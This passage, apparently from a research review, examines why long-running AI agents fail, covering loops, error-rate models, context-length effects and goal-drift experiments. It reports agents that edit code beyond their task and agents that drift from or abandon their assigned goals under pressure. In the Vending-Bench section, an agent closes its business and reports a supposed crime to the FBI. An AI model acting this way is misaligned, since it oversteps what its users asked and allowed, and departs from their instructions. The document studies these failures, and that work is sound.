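- In 20.5 percent, it received an explicit error and did not find a way around it. Agents often changed the failed action only slightly and got the same error again.

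Agents that never found the information had often opened the right app. They then switched back and forth between calendar views, repeated searches in the file manager, or stayed on a page without the answer. In a task about a calendar conflict, an agent may read the rules and the spreadsheet on the computer but fail to find the correct time on the phone. It then uses its whole budget looking for that time and never starts updating the spreadsheet.

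The scaffold may have contributed to the repetition. Four of the five systems received a text history of only the last ten steps. At step 30, such an agent could no longer read what it had tried at step 15, so it might repeat the same search.

The failures in *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) were much more repetitive. *SkillDAG* gives agents a searchable library of instructions. In one test, MiniMax-M2.7 used it for 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a cap of 30 steps each. In 32 of the 46 failures, the agent looped through actions that returned "Nothing happens". Most often, it tried to use an object that was not in the current room, then searched the library for more instructions instead of walking to the object.

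In eight other failures, the agent explored correctly but ran out of steps. In the remaining six, it stopped early in the wrong final state, usually because it had placed an object without first cleaning, heating or cooling it. In total, 38 runs reached the step cap, so they must include 30 of the loops as well as the eight correct explorations. Counting exhausted budgets would not distinguish these two groups.

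The environments partly explain the contrast. ALFWorld returns an explicit message when an action has no effect, which makes loops easy to identify. On a phone, a different calendar view is a new observation even if it contains nothing useful, so a fruitless search can run long without an exact repeat.

The model matters too. With the same library, GPT-5.2-codex completed 93.6 percent of the ALFWorld tasks, leaving only nine failures of any kind. Loops also seem to have become rarer among coding agents. *RepoLaunch* (2026) attributes less than 4 percent of recent models' failures to repeated unsuccessful edits, compared with 23.4 percent for GPT-4 in the original study of SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

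Sometimes the scaffold causes the retries. Zeng and colleagues found that three scaffolds started commands in the wrong Python environment on software-repair tasks, so imports failed and agents tried again in many runs. One of these scaffolds, Kimi Code CLI, also offered the model a timeout setting but rejected calls that used it, so the model had to repeat the call. A stronger model might have worked around these faults sooner, but fixing the scaffolds would have made the workarounds unnecessary.

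### Side tasks

An agent can also spend steps on work that nobody requested. Saccone and Garikapati of Google measured one source of such work, "TODO" comments in code, in *Agent Distraction* (2026), using records of millions of coding sessions. Programmers often leave these comments as reminders, with a bug report number, and the comments tend to stay long after someone has fixed or abandoned the bug.

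Agents came across such a comment in 13 percent of the sessions in which they read files. They ignored it in 94 percent of encounters and acted on the bug in the other 6 percent. In 83 percent of the cases where they acted, the developer had not asked them to. Multiplying the 13, 6 and 83 percent figures suggests that agents made unrequested detours in roughly one file-reading session in 150.

Of the unrequested detours, 41 percent concerned bugs that were already fixed or obsolete. Another 57 percent concerned open bugs. In most of these, the agent only looked the bug up, but in 39 percent it edited code. In one case, an agent investigating something else edited a program for downloading models until the developer objected that this went beyond the task.

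Saccone and Garikapati found that sessions with one of these unrequested detours took 70 percent more steps, used 77 percent more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105 percent longer than sessions without one. They controlled for the developer, task type, code complexity, number of files read and several other factors. An agent that tends to wander for other reasons may also be more likely to follow a comment, so the comments may not have caused all of the difference.

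The figures measure extra steps, not failures, and many of these agents may have finished the original job. But with a 70 percent increase, an agent that normally needs 35 steps would need about 60, and would fail under a 50-step limit.

Looking briefly at an old bug is a side task, but not necessarily goal drift. In the invented run, working on the date warning was both a side task and goal drift.

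### Types of wasted iteration

Repeated reading is the remaining common form of waste. Zeng and colleagues cite opening an unchanged file several times and repeating a lookup in an unchanged database. *CARE-PO* also counts rechecking a result the agent has already confirmed. Rereading was a minor problem in *DetourBench*, where duplicate and invalid accesses together made up 2 to 4 percent of accesses in successful runs.

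The evidence supports four broad types:

| Type | What the agent does | When the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Repeats an action, or a close variant, with the same result | A temporary fault may make a retry reasonable |
| Plausible wrong branch | Takes new, valid steps that lead to no solution | The steps may have ruled out a real possibility |
| Side task | Works on something outside the user's request | The task may depend on that work |
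| Repeated reading | Fetches information it already has | The information may have changed, or compaction may have removed it |

A program can find most loops and repeated reading by comparing each action and its result with earlier ones. To find a side task, it also has to compare each action with the user's request. Plausible wrong branches are the hardest to identify during a run, because each step can be valid, new and relevant to the request. They also seem to take up much of the budget in the benchmarks that measure waste most closely.

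## Does a long context make an agent worse at steps it can do?

In controlled tests, a model's accuracy on single steps falls as the context grows, and it falls further when the context contains the model's own mistakes. The higher failure rate of agents on longer runs isn't enough to show this, because an agent with a small, constant chance of error at each step would also fail more often on longer runs. The clearest evidence comes from small models and from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the stronger models in the same tests often lose much less accuracy. In tests of full agents, part of the decline comes from extra work and from information that the agent has to recall.

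### Long runs can fail without drift

Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

p^n = 0.5

n × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, n is −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, n is about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes n about ten times larger because n is close to 0.69 / (1 − p) when the error rate is small.

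If a single wrong step fails the run, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right fails about 40 percent of its 50-step runs and 63 percent of its 100-step runs, even though it is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Context drift plays a part only if the agent's success rate per step falls as the run gets longer.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models reasoning in this way, with an error rate that rises in a straight line:

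ε(d) = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the starting error rate, d is the number of steps so far, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its own earlier results well. If the error rate stays at 1 percent, half the runs fail by step 69. If it starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.02 percentage points per step, reaching 2 percent at step 50, half fail by about step 47.

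We can't distinguish the two cases from the success rate at a single length, since a constant p of 0.985 also gives one half at 47 steps. Comparing two lengths helps, because doubling the length squares the success rate if p is constant, so 80 percent becomes 64 percent. A larger drop suggests that p has fallen, provided the later steps are no harder than the earlier ones.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and notes that it also assumes no self-correction. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes can last longer than the formula predicts.

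### Success rates on longer tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error model to data from METR, which evaluates AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, so p becomes the agent's chance of getting through the work that human does in one minute, and the 50 percent time horizon becomes the agent's half-life.

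Under the model, an agent's 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

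These ratios mean that agents fail on some fairly short tasks, and that their success rate then declines more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant error rate predicts. Ord concluded in 2026 that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, whereas drift would make it rise.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in the original paper. Suppose the chance of success at each step is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.999 on the other half. About 5 percent of runs fail on the first step. After 20 steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and only about 1.2 percent of them fail on the next step. The overall failure rate per step has dropped, although the rate on each task stayed the same.

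*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success-versus-length curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, two runs of n steps both succeed with probability p^(2n), the same as one run of 2n steps. If the failure rate rises during a task, the long run is less likely to succeed than the two short runs are to both succeed.

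When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the 95 percent interval did not clearly show a falling failure rate for any model. For all five leading models in the first data release, including GPT-5, comparisons between separate batches of runs pointed to a rising rate. In a second release, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even the first result may not be due to drift, because tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as difficult for an agent. Telling these explanations apart requires experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

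### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues built a task whose steps are all equally simple. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 57 and the next word stands for −45, the correct answer is 12. The prompt supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and each word determines the next step, so the task tests only whether the model can carry out the steps.

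Seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. This is direct evidence that p was not constant, because the scoring checks only whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later answers wrong.

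The models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly when Sinha and colleagues tested each alone. They made more errors when they also had to keep a running total.

As a run continues, the context gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100, so the history had the same number of turns each time.

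Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they made more of the earlier answers wrong. In this second effect, which they call self-conditioning, a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own mistakes. This may be because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

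Length affected larger models less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, so size had not removed self-conditioning.

Reasoning did remove this effect in one family of models. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the scaffold deleted the reasoning from previous turns. Either fact might explain the result, and so might their training, which rewards correct answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

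*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar problem in ten frontier and open-weight models. The more wrong answers the context contained, the more likely a model was to repeat them, even on problems it could otherwise solve. The wrong answers were random, so the effect did not depend on the model having made those mistakes itself.

It is harder to tell how much self-conditioning contributes to agent failures. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48 percent on ALFWorld resembled it. But they looked for repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't come up with another approach.

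*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that experiments on self-conditioning change only the written history. When an agent deletes the wrong line of a program, the context records the edit and the file on disk is also broken, and either can cause the next failure.

### Length without distraction

A long context usually contains irrelevant material that could distract a model or hide the facts it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short tasks, put filler between the facts and the question, and checked whether the model could still recite both word for word.

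The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the model still recited 97 percent of the problems exactly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy fell from 63 to 39 percent. The model could evidently find the right facts, but recitation and answering were separate tests, so this doesn't prove that it used those facts while answering.

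Du and colleagues then made the filler progressively less distracting. The table gives the loss of accuracy for Llama at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points:

| Filler | Sum of three variables | School math | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 85 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Blank space between facts and question | 48 | 7 | 20 | 32 |
| Blank space before both | 20 | 7 | 19 | 18 |
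| Filler that the model cannot attend to | 50 | 20 | 21 | 50 |

Lengthening the context with blank space adds almost no distracting content. Putting the blank space before the facts and the question also keeps them next to each other, so the model doesn't have to connect distant passages.

In the last and strictest control, Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the filler, so it could use only the text of the original short problem. The facts and the question were still thousands of tokens apart, so the remaining drop in performance must come from their positions. Du and colleagues suggest that models handle such distances poorly because of how often those distances occur in training.

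If length is the problem, a shorter prompt should help. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small model, copy out the relevant facts and then answer from that copy alone. When the original prompt was about 26,000 tokens long, this raised its accuracy on school math from 36 to 67 percent.

These lengths are short for an agent. The example run from the first section, which adds 2,000 tokens per turn, reaches 30,000 tokens at turn 15. But an agent's history is rarely blank space, and much of it may be useful.

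### More steps or more text?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) argues that an agent's performance depends on the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Nine models, mostly older or small ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, carried out sequences of operations, for example updating several account balances. In one condition a model saw its full history, and in another it performed the same number of operations with a shortened history.

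Shortening the history made matters worse. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent with the full history and by half with the shortened one. This is good evidence against cutting the history indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that length is harmless, because shortening may also have removed results the model still needed.

By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on the running-sum task improved when they kept only the most recent turns. In that task, the model needs only the latest total from its history. Whether a shorter context helps therefore depends on what the scaffold removes.

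Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. Models rarely recovered from an error, so part of this decline may come from earlier mistakes that carried over into later answers.

A different result gives stronger evidence that p fell. In a tool-use task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by opening one item to learn the location of the next. With a constant p, success at 16 links should be the square of success at 8:

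| Model | Success at 8 links | Expected at 16 links | Observed at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

Each percentage seems to come from only 15 runs, and one small model did better at 16 links than at 4, so the results are noisy. Still, the two largest gaps are too big for chance to explain easily. Long context may not be the only cause, because Mittal found that replies in an unusable format also became more common as runs got longer.

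### Web agents with long histories

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents on live websites. They took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two parts. The second part left out a detail that the agent had to recall from the first. For example, after finding hotels near an airport, the agent might be asked to find restaurants near "that airport".

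Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, and they moved the browser to the last page of those tasks. Without the inserted records, the four models succeeded in 40 to 50 percent of cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44 to 3 percent, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46 to 21 percent.

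Chung and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to loops and to agents losing track of their objective, but their counts only partly support this. Loops were the most common failure for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often used up their steps without looping, in many cases by searching the wrong part of a site or the wrong site. The mix of failure types showed no clear trend with context length, so although many runs ended in loops, loops don't explain why longer histories led to more failures.

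Chung and colleagues counted retrieval as successful if the agent returned to the right website. Retrieval failed in about half of the unsuccessful runs with Llama 4 and o4-mini, 64 percent of those with Claude 3.7 and 77 percent of those with GPT-4.1. In most of these cases, the agent continued the last unrelated task, so it had also lost track of its objective. These results don't support the contrast in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, which attributes the drop to lost objectives and loops "rather than to outright retrieval failure".

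Memory problems probably explain only part of the drop in success. Among the runs that returned to the right website, GPT-4.1 completed about 25 percent and o4-mini 37 percent, still below their success rates without the inserted records. But these agents had to use some of their steps to get back to the site, whereas agents in the baseline could continue from where they were.

The experiment therefore shows that a long, unrelated history can greatly reduce an agent's success, but it doesn't show that such a history makes agents worse at steps they can do. Success dropped sharply as soon as Chung and colleagues inserted any records, which suggests that the change of task mattered as well as the number of tokens.

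### The same task in a larger environment

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the instructions fixed and enlarged the environment instead. In one of their 15 tasks, an agent collects exam details from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The small version has few courses and the large version has many. They measured the size of an environment by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all the relevant information. Each model made 75 attempts at each size:

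| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 84% | 65% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 60% | 52% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 40% | 36% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 61% | 45% | 11% | 7% |

A larger environment also gives the agent more work. With ten times as many courses, the agent has about ten times as many exams to enter, and one mistake fails the task.

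The constant-error model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Claude succeeded in 96 percent of attempts at 8,000 tokens. If the work grew in proportion to the text and Claude's reliability stayed the same, its success rate would be 0.96^4, or 85 percent, at 32,000 tokens, 72 percent at 64,000 and 52 percent at 128,000. The observed success rates were 84, 65 and 34 percent.

Extra work could therefore explain most of Claude's decline up to 64,000 tokens. This estimate is rough, because the 96 percent success rate is based on three failures in 75 attempts, and the work in some tasks may not grow in proportion to the text. GPT-5.2 declined much more slowly than the same calculation predicts, which suggests that many of its failures at 8,000 tokens had little to do with the amount of text.

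Truncation may also explain part of Claude's shortfall at 128,000 tokens. Its runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its context window, and the scaffold removed the oldest text when the window was full. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, well within their windows, so truncation probably doesn't explain their declines.

Individual runs provide more direct signs of trouble. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later miscopied it as 2.46, even though the correct value was in its context.

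Another agent was searching a shop for certain products. It retrieved the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Zeng, Huang and He interpret this as impatience caused by a long context. But the same behavior would have succeeded in a shop with fewer than 100 products, so the small version of the task could not have revealed the problem.

The agents did better when they could write short programs that called the tools and returned only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 39 to 49 percent. The programs kept intermediate output out of the context, but they also handled repetitive steps such as going through every page of a catalog, so the gain can't be attributed to the shorter context alone.

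### Which part of a step fails?

A single score for each run can hide the failure of one skill when the others still work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored three skills separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead of copying and adding.

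The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps across 20 runs. The rate of errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 percent per step. The model got worse at recognizing duplicates, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.2 percent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second.

The steps became harder as the run went on, which may explain some of what looks like drift. Only the later records included repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier. The model did not get worse at recognizing codes repeated after 5 or 40 records, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it marked new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first, possibly because it had many more old codes to confuse them with.

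Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter failed in all 20 runs, but errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase. Adding a list of the codes seen so far to the context reduced mistakes with duplicates, but it also made the counter fail in every run.

The counter depended on what the model had last written. When Serval raised one of the counter's earlier values by 10, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With the correct count included in each new message, it recovered in all 20, usually after one step.

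The same reminder also kept the counter from failing when irrelevant text was present. In runs of 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant block alone, in 19 when Serval added neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. The count in the reminder came from a program that already had the correct count. An agent's scaffold can supply such a reminder only for information it tracks reliably itself.

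The prompts in the original tests never exceeded 24,401 tokens, about 60 percent of the context window, so a model can lose track of a simple value long before its context is full. But a larger sum is more demanding than a counter, and these results come from one small model on one artificial task.

### Older and newer models

The largest losses from length alone were in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Du and colleagues also tested larger commercial models of that period with 30,000 tokens of blank space. GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable sums, 1 point on multiple choice, 3 on programming and 7 on school math. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school math. The Claude results are hard to use because the published figures for variable sums and programming are identical, which suggests a copying error.

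Reasoning models can also carry out far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add with at least 80 percent success. DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the error rate is constant across steps, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

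Larger models were also better at recognizing duplicates. After step 173, Qwen3-8B made its first duplicate error about 8 times as often per step as Qwen3-14B and 28 times as often as Qwen3-32B. However, Qwen3-32B made counter errors in 2 of its 20 runs, while Qwen3-8B made none.

Newer agents, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, still struggle in large environments. But both models came out in December 2025, and *LOCA-bench* increased the amount of work along with the amount of text, so their results don't isolate the effect of length. Measuring that effect on the models of late 2026 would require a test like Du and colleagues' that lengthens the context but leaves the steps unchanged.

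## Do agents lose sight of the goal, and what pulls them away?

Agents drift from their goals, often without forgetting them. In several experiments, agents stated their goal correctly but acted on a different one. The newer models in these tests mostly resisted emails and news articles that argued for another goal, but many drifted when given a history in which a weaker agent had already done so. Other failed runs began to go wrong when the agent lost track of the facts rather than the goal.

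### A fund with two conflicting goals

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent manages the portfolio in steps of one quarter. It receives money to invest and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it can look up each company's carbon emissions. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, sets its goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing emissions.

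The stocks with high expected growth also have high emissions, and the low-emission stocks grow slowly, so no purchase serves both goals. In a sample quarter from another version of the study, *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), the high-emission stocks were forecast to grow 8 to 11 percent per quarter and the low-emission ones less than 2 percent.

The simulation then pulls the agent toward the other goal in four ways:

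- news articles about the fund's troubles or its competitors' success
- emails from unhappy investors and employees
- technical questions from coworkers that have nothing to do with either goal
- articles that praise the fund's new direction once the agent has started to drift

None of these messages contains an instruction to change the agent's goal. In one email, a pension fund says that it needs a 7 percent annual return to pay its retirees and blames the fund's environmental rules for the shortfall.

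In one test, this pressure lasted for 30 quarters. In another, called goal switching, the prompt told the agent to maximize profit until the fund held $5 billion, and from then on to minimize emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The fund crossed that threshold after 2 to 64 quarters regardless of what the agent did, and the agent had to notice this itself by checking the total. Arike and colleagues scored the ten quarters after the crossing, with and without added pressure.

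They computed two scores, each averaged over 20 runs. The score for drift through actions is

GD(actions) = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that serve its goal. The baseline is a run without pressure that starts with an empty portfolio. If the agent invests 80 percent of its money in the right stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

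The score for drift through inaction applies only to goal switching:

GD(inaction) = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline)

Here ψ is the share of the final portfolio still held in stocks that serve the earlier profit goal. An agent that ends with 70 percent in such stocks, compared with 10 percent in the baseline, scores 0.6.

Unspent money also raises the first score, so a high value doesn't prove that the agent adopted the competing goal. In one example, an agent meant to minimize emissions had $21.3 million to invest. It put half into low-emission companies and tried to put the rest into two oil companies, as a compromise with unhappy investors. Neither oil company was for sale that quarter, so that half stayed unspent. This agent was drifting, but one that had just neglected to spend that half would have received the same score.

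### Results by model

The four models behaved quite differently:

| Model | Pressure away from a profit goal, short prompt | Goal switching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through actions in 240 runs, but 0.72 through inaction after 64 quarters with pressure |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift, more after longer first phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost no drift through actions, but growing drift through inaction |
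| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

The short prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was to minimize emissions, scores under pressure were lower, at 0.25 to 0.37. A longer prompt also told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore the alternative. The added instructions nearly eliminated drift under pressure.

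The scores for the short prompt probably overstate drift, because the baseline runs always used the longer prompt. An agent told only to maximize profit may give some weight to emissions starting in the first quarter. Its score would then reflect a looser reading of the instructions as well as any change over time.

Three of the four models drifted substantially under goal switching, even though it always used the more explicit wording. The longest first phase averaged about 91,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, which means much of the drift was a failure to undo earlier decisions.

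Each model's 20 runs continued from the same recorded first phase, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on what happened in that phase.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one. With pressure added, GPT-4o mini named the competing goal, or a mixture of the original and competing goals, in a large majority of runs. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku still remembered its instructions and recited both phases accurately, but said it had abandoned the environmental limits and now selected stocks purely for growth.

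### Distance from the instructions or examples of other behavior?

A longer first phase puts more text between the instructions and the current decision, adds more examples of the agent pursuing profit, and leaves the agent with a more complicated portfolio. Arike and colleagues tested these possible causes of goal drift separately.

To test whether distance from the original goal causes drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, then applied the usual pressure. Drift was much lower than after a real first phase and rose only slightly with length. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. Length alone can make models less accurate at individual steps, as the previous section showed, but here it had little effect on which goal they pursued.

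To test the role of examples, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's text, tool calls and tool results with a meaningless sentence. An agent that only copied this pattern would write nonsense, buy nothing and receive the maximum drift score. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies in the history, and models that had drifted more in the original test tended to be more susceptible to this effect.

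Arike and colleagues conclude that the main cause is pattern-matching, in which the agent continues the behavior it sees in its context. This would explain why an explicit prompt is enough under pressure, when the agent can keep doing what it has done since the first quarter, but not after a switch, when it has to depart from its earlier behavior.

The nonsense test is weak support for this conclusion. An agent that copies gibberish has stopped working, which is different from pursuing profit. For the three models that drifted, the six correlations between drift in this test and in the original range from 0.16 to 0.89, but each is based on only five phase lengths. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only one does. Two quantities that both rise with length will also correlate even if they don't share a cause. Arike and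 colleagues themselves call the evidence suggestive.

In a third, more convincing test, they erased the history at the end of the first phase but left the portfolio and system prompt unchanged. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the first phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause. Together with the distance test, this suggests that the content of the history causes the drift. The agent may be copying its earlier actions, or its earlier arguments for profit may still persuade it.

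The effect resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions in the fund were correct when the agent took them.

Arike and colleagues also had models continue runs in which another model had completed the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude began to drift when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the two models still differed greatly in how much they drifted.

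### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* takes up this idea with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tested Gemini and Claude both with and without written reasoning, or "thinking". They used the same simulated fund, with ten runs per experiment, but a different score:

GD(t) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

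A is the money invested in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget at step t. The score is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if all of it works against the goal. The score reflects current holdings rather than the sum of past purchases, so an agent that drifts can return to 0.

Under direct pressure for 30 quarters, all the newer models stayed at zero drift apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted.

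Each newer model was then given the same 30-quarter run, in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking adopted the drift and generally increased it. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

Newer models found it harder to take over after a goal switch. GPT-4o-mini first minimized emissions for 16 or 32 quarters. It was then supposed to maximize profit for ten quarters, after which a newer model took over for ten more. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently scored zero. Most of the other models recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks they had inherited.

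The researchers count this as goal drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its total budget. But GPT-5-mini, which had consistently followed the goal perfectly after taking over a drifted run, no longer did so when they removed the statement that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio. Some apparent drift is therefore uncertainty about what the instructions require.

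In a takeover, the newer model inherits the portfolio as well as the history. It has to sell existing stocks to reach zero, while a model that starts with an empty portfolio only has to buy the right ones. Erasing the history while keeping the portfolio, as Arike and colleagues did, would separate the two effects. The takeovers also used a single drifted run, and a different one might have affected the same models differently.

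A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing it. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately and reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude with thinking usually switched.

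How strictly a model obeys the system prompt predicts little about how well it resists drift. The researchers tested obedience by having a user message directly contradict the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Gemini usually obeyed the user, yet it had switched goals reliably when the system prompt changed.

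The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, where the agent ordered a queue of emergency-room patients. Its goal was to put insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed it to prioritize the most severe cases. The drift score was the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. When the newer models took over a run that GPT-4o-mini had conducted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Each result comes from five runs.

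Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. The models may also have already tended to put certain patients first. Either way, the effect of a drifted history varies between tasks.

### Breakdowns in a vending business

The fund deliberately tempts the agent with a second goal, while *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests what happens without one. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders products by email, sets prices and tells a helper agent to restock the machine. Each task is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages and process about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes outside that window.

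The main score is net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude could run the business. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and worked out that it sold more on weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing.

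Many breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. The helper then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI.
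- o3-mini searched for someone to resolve the problem, then began writing out its tool calls as ordinary text. It could not act for the remaining 1,300 or so messages.
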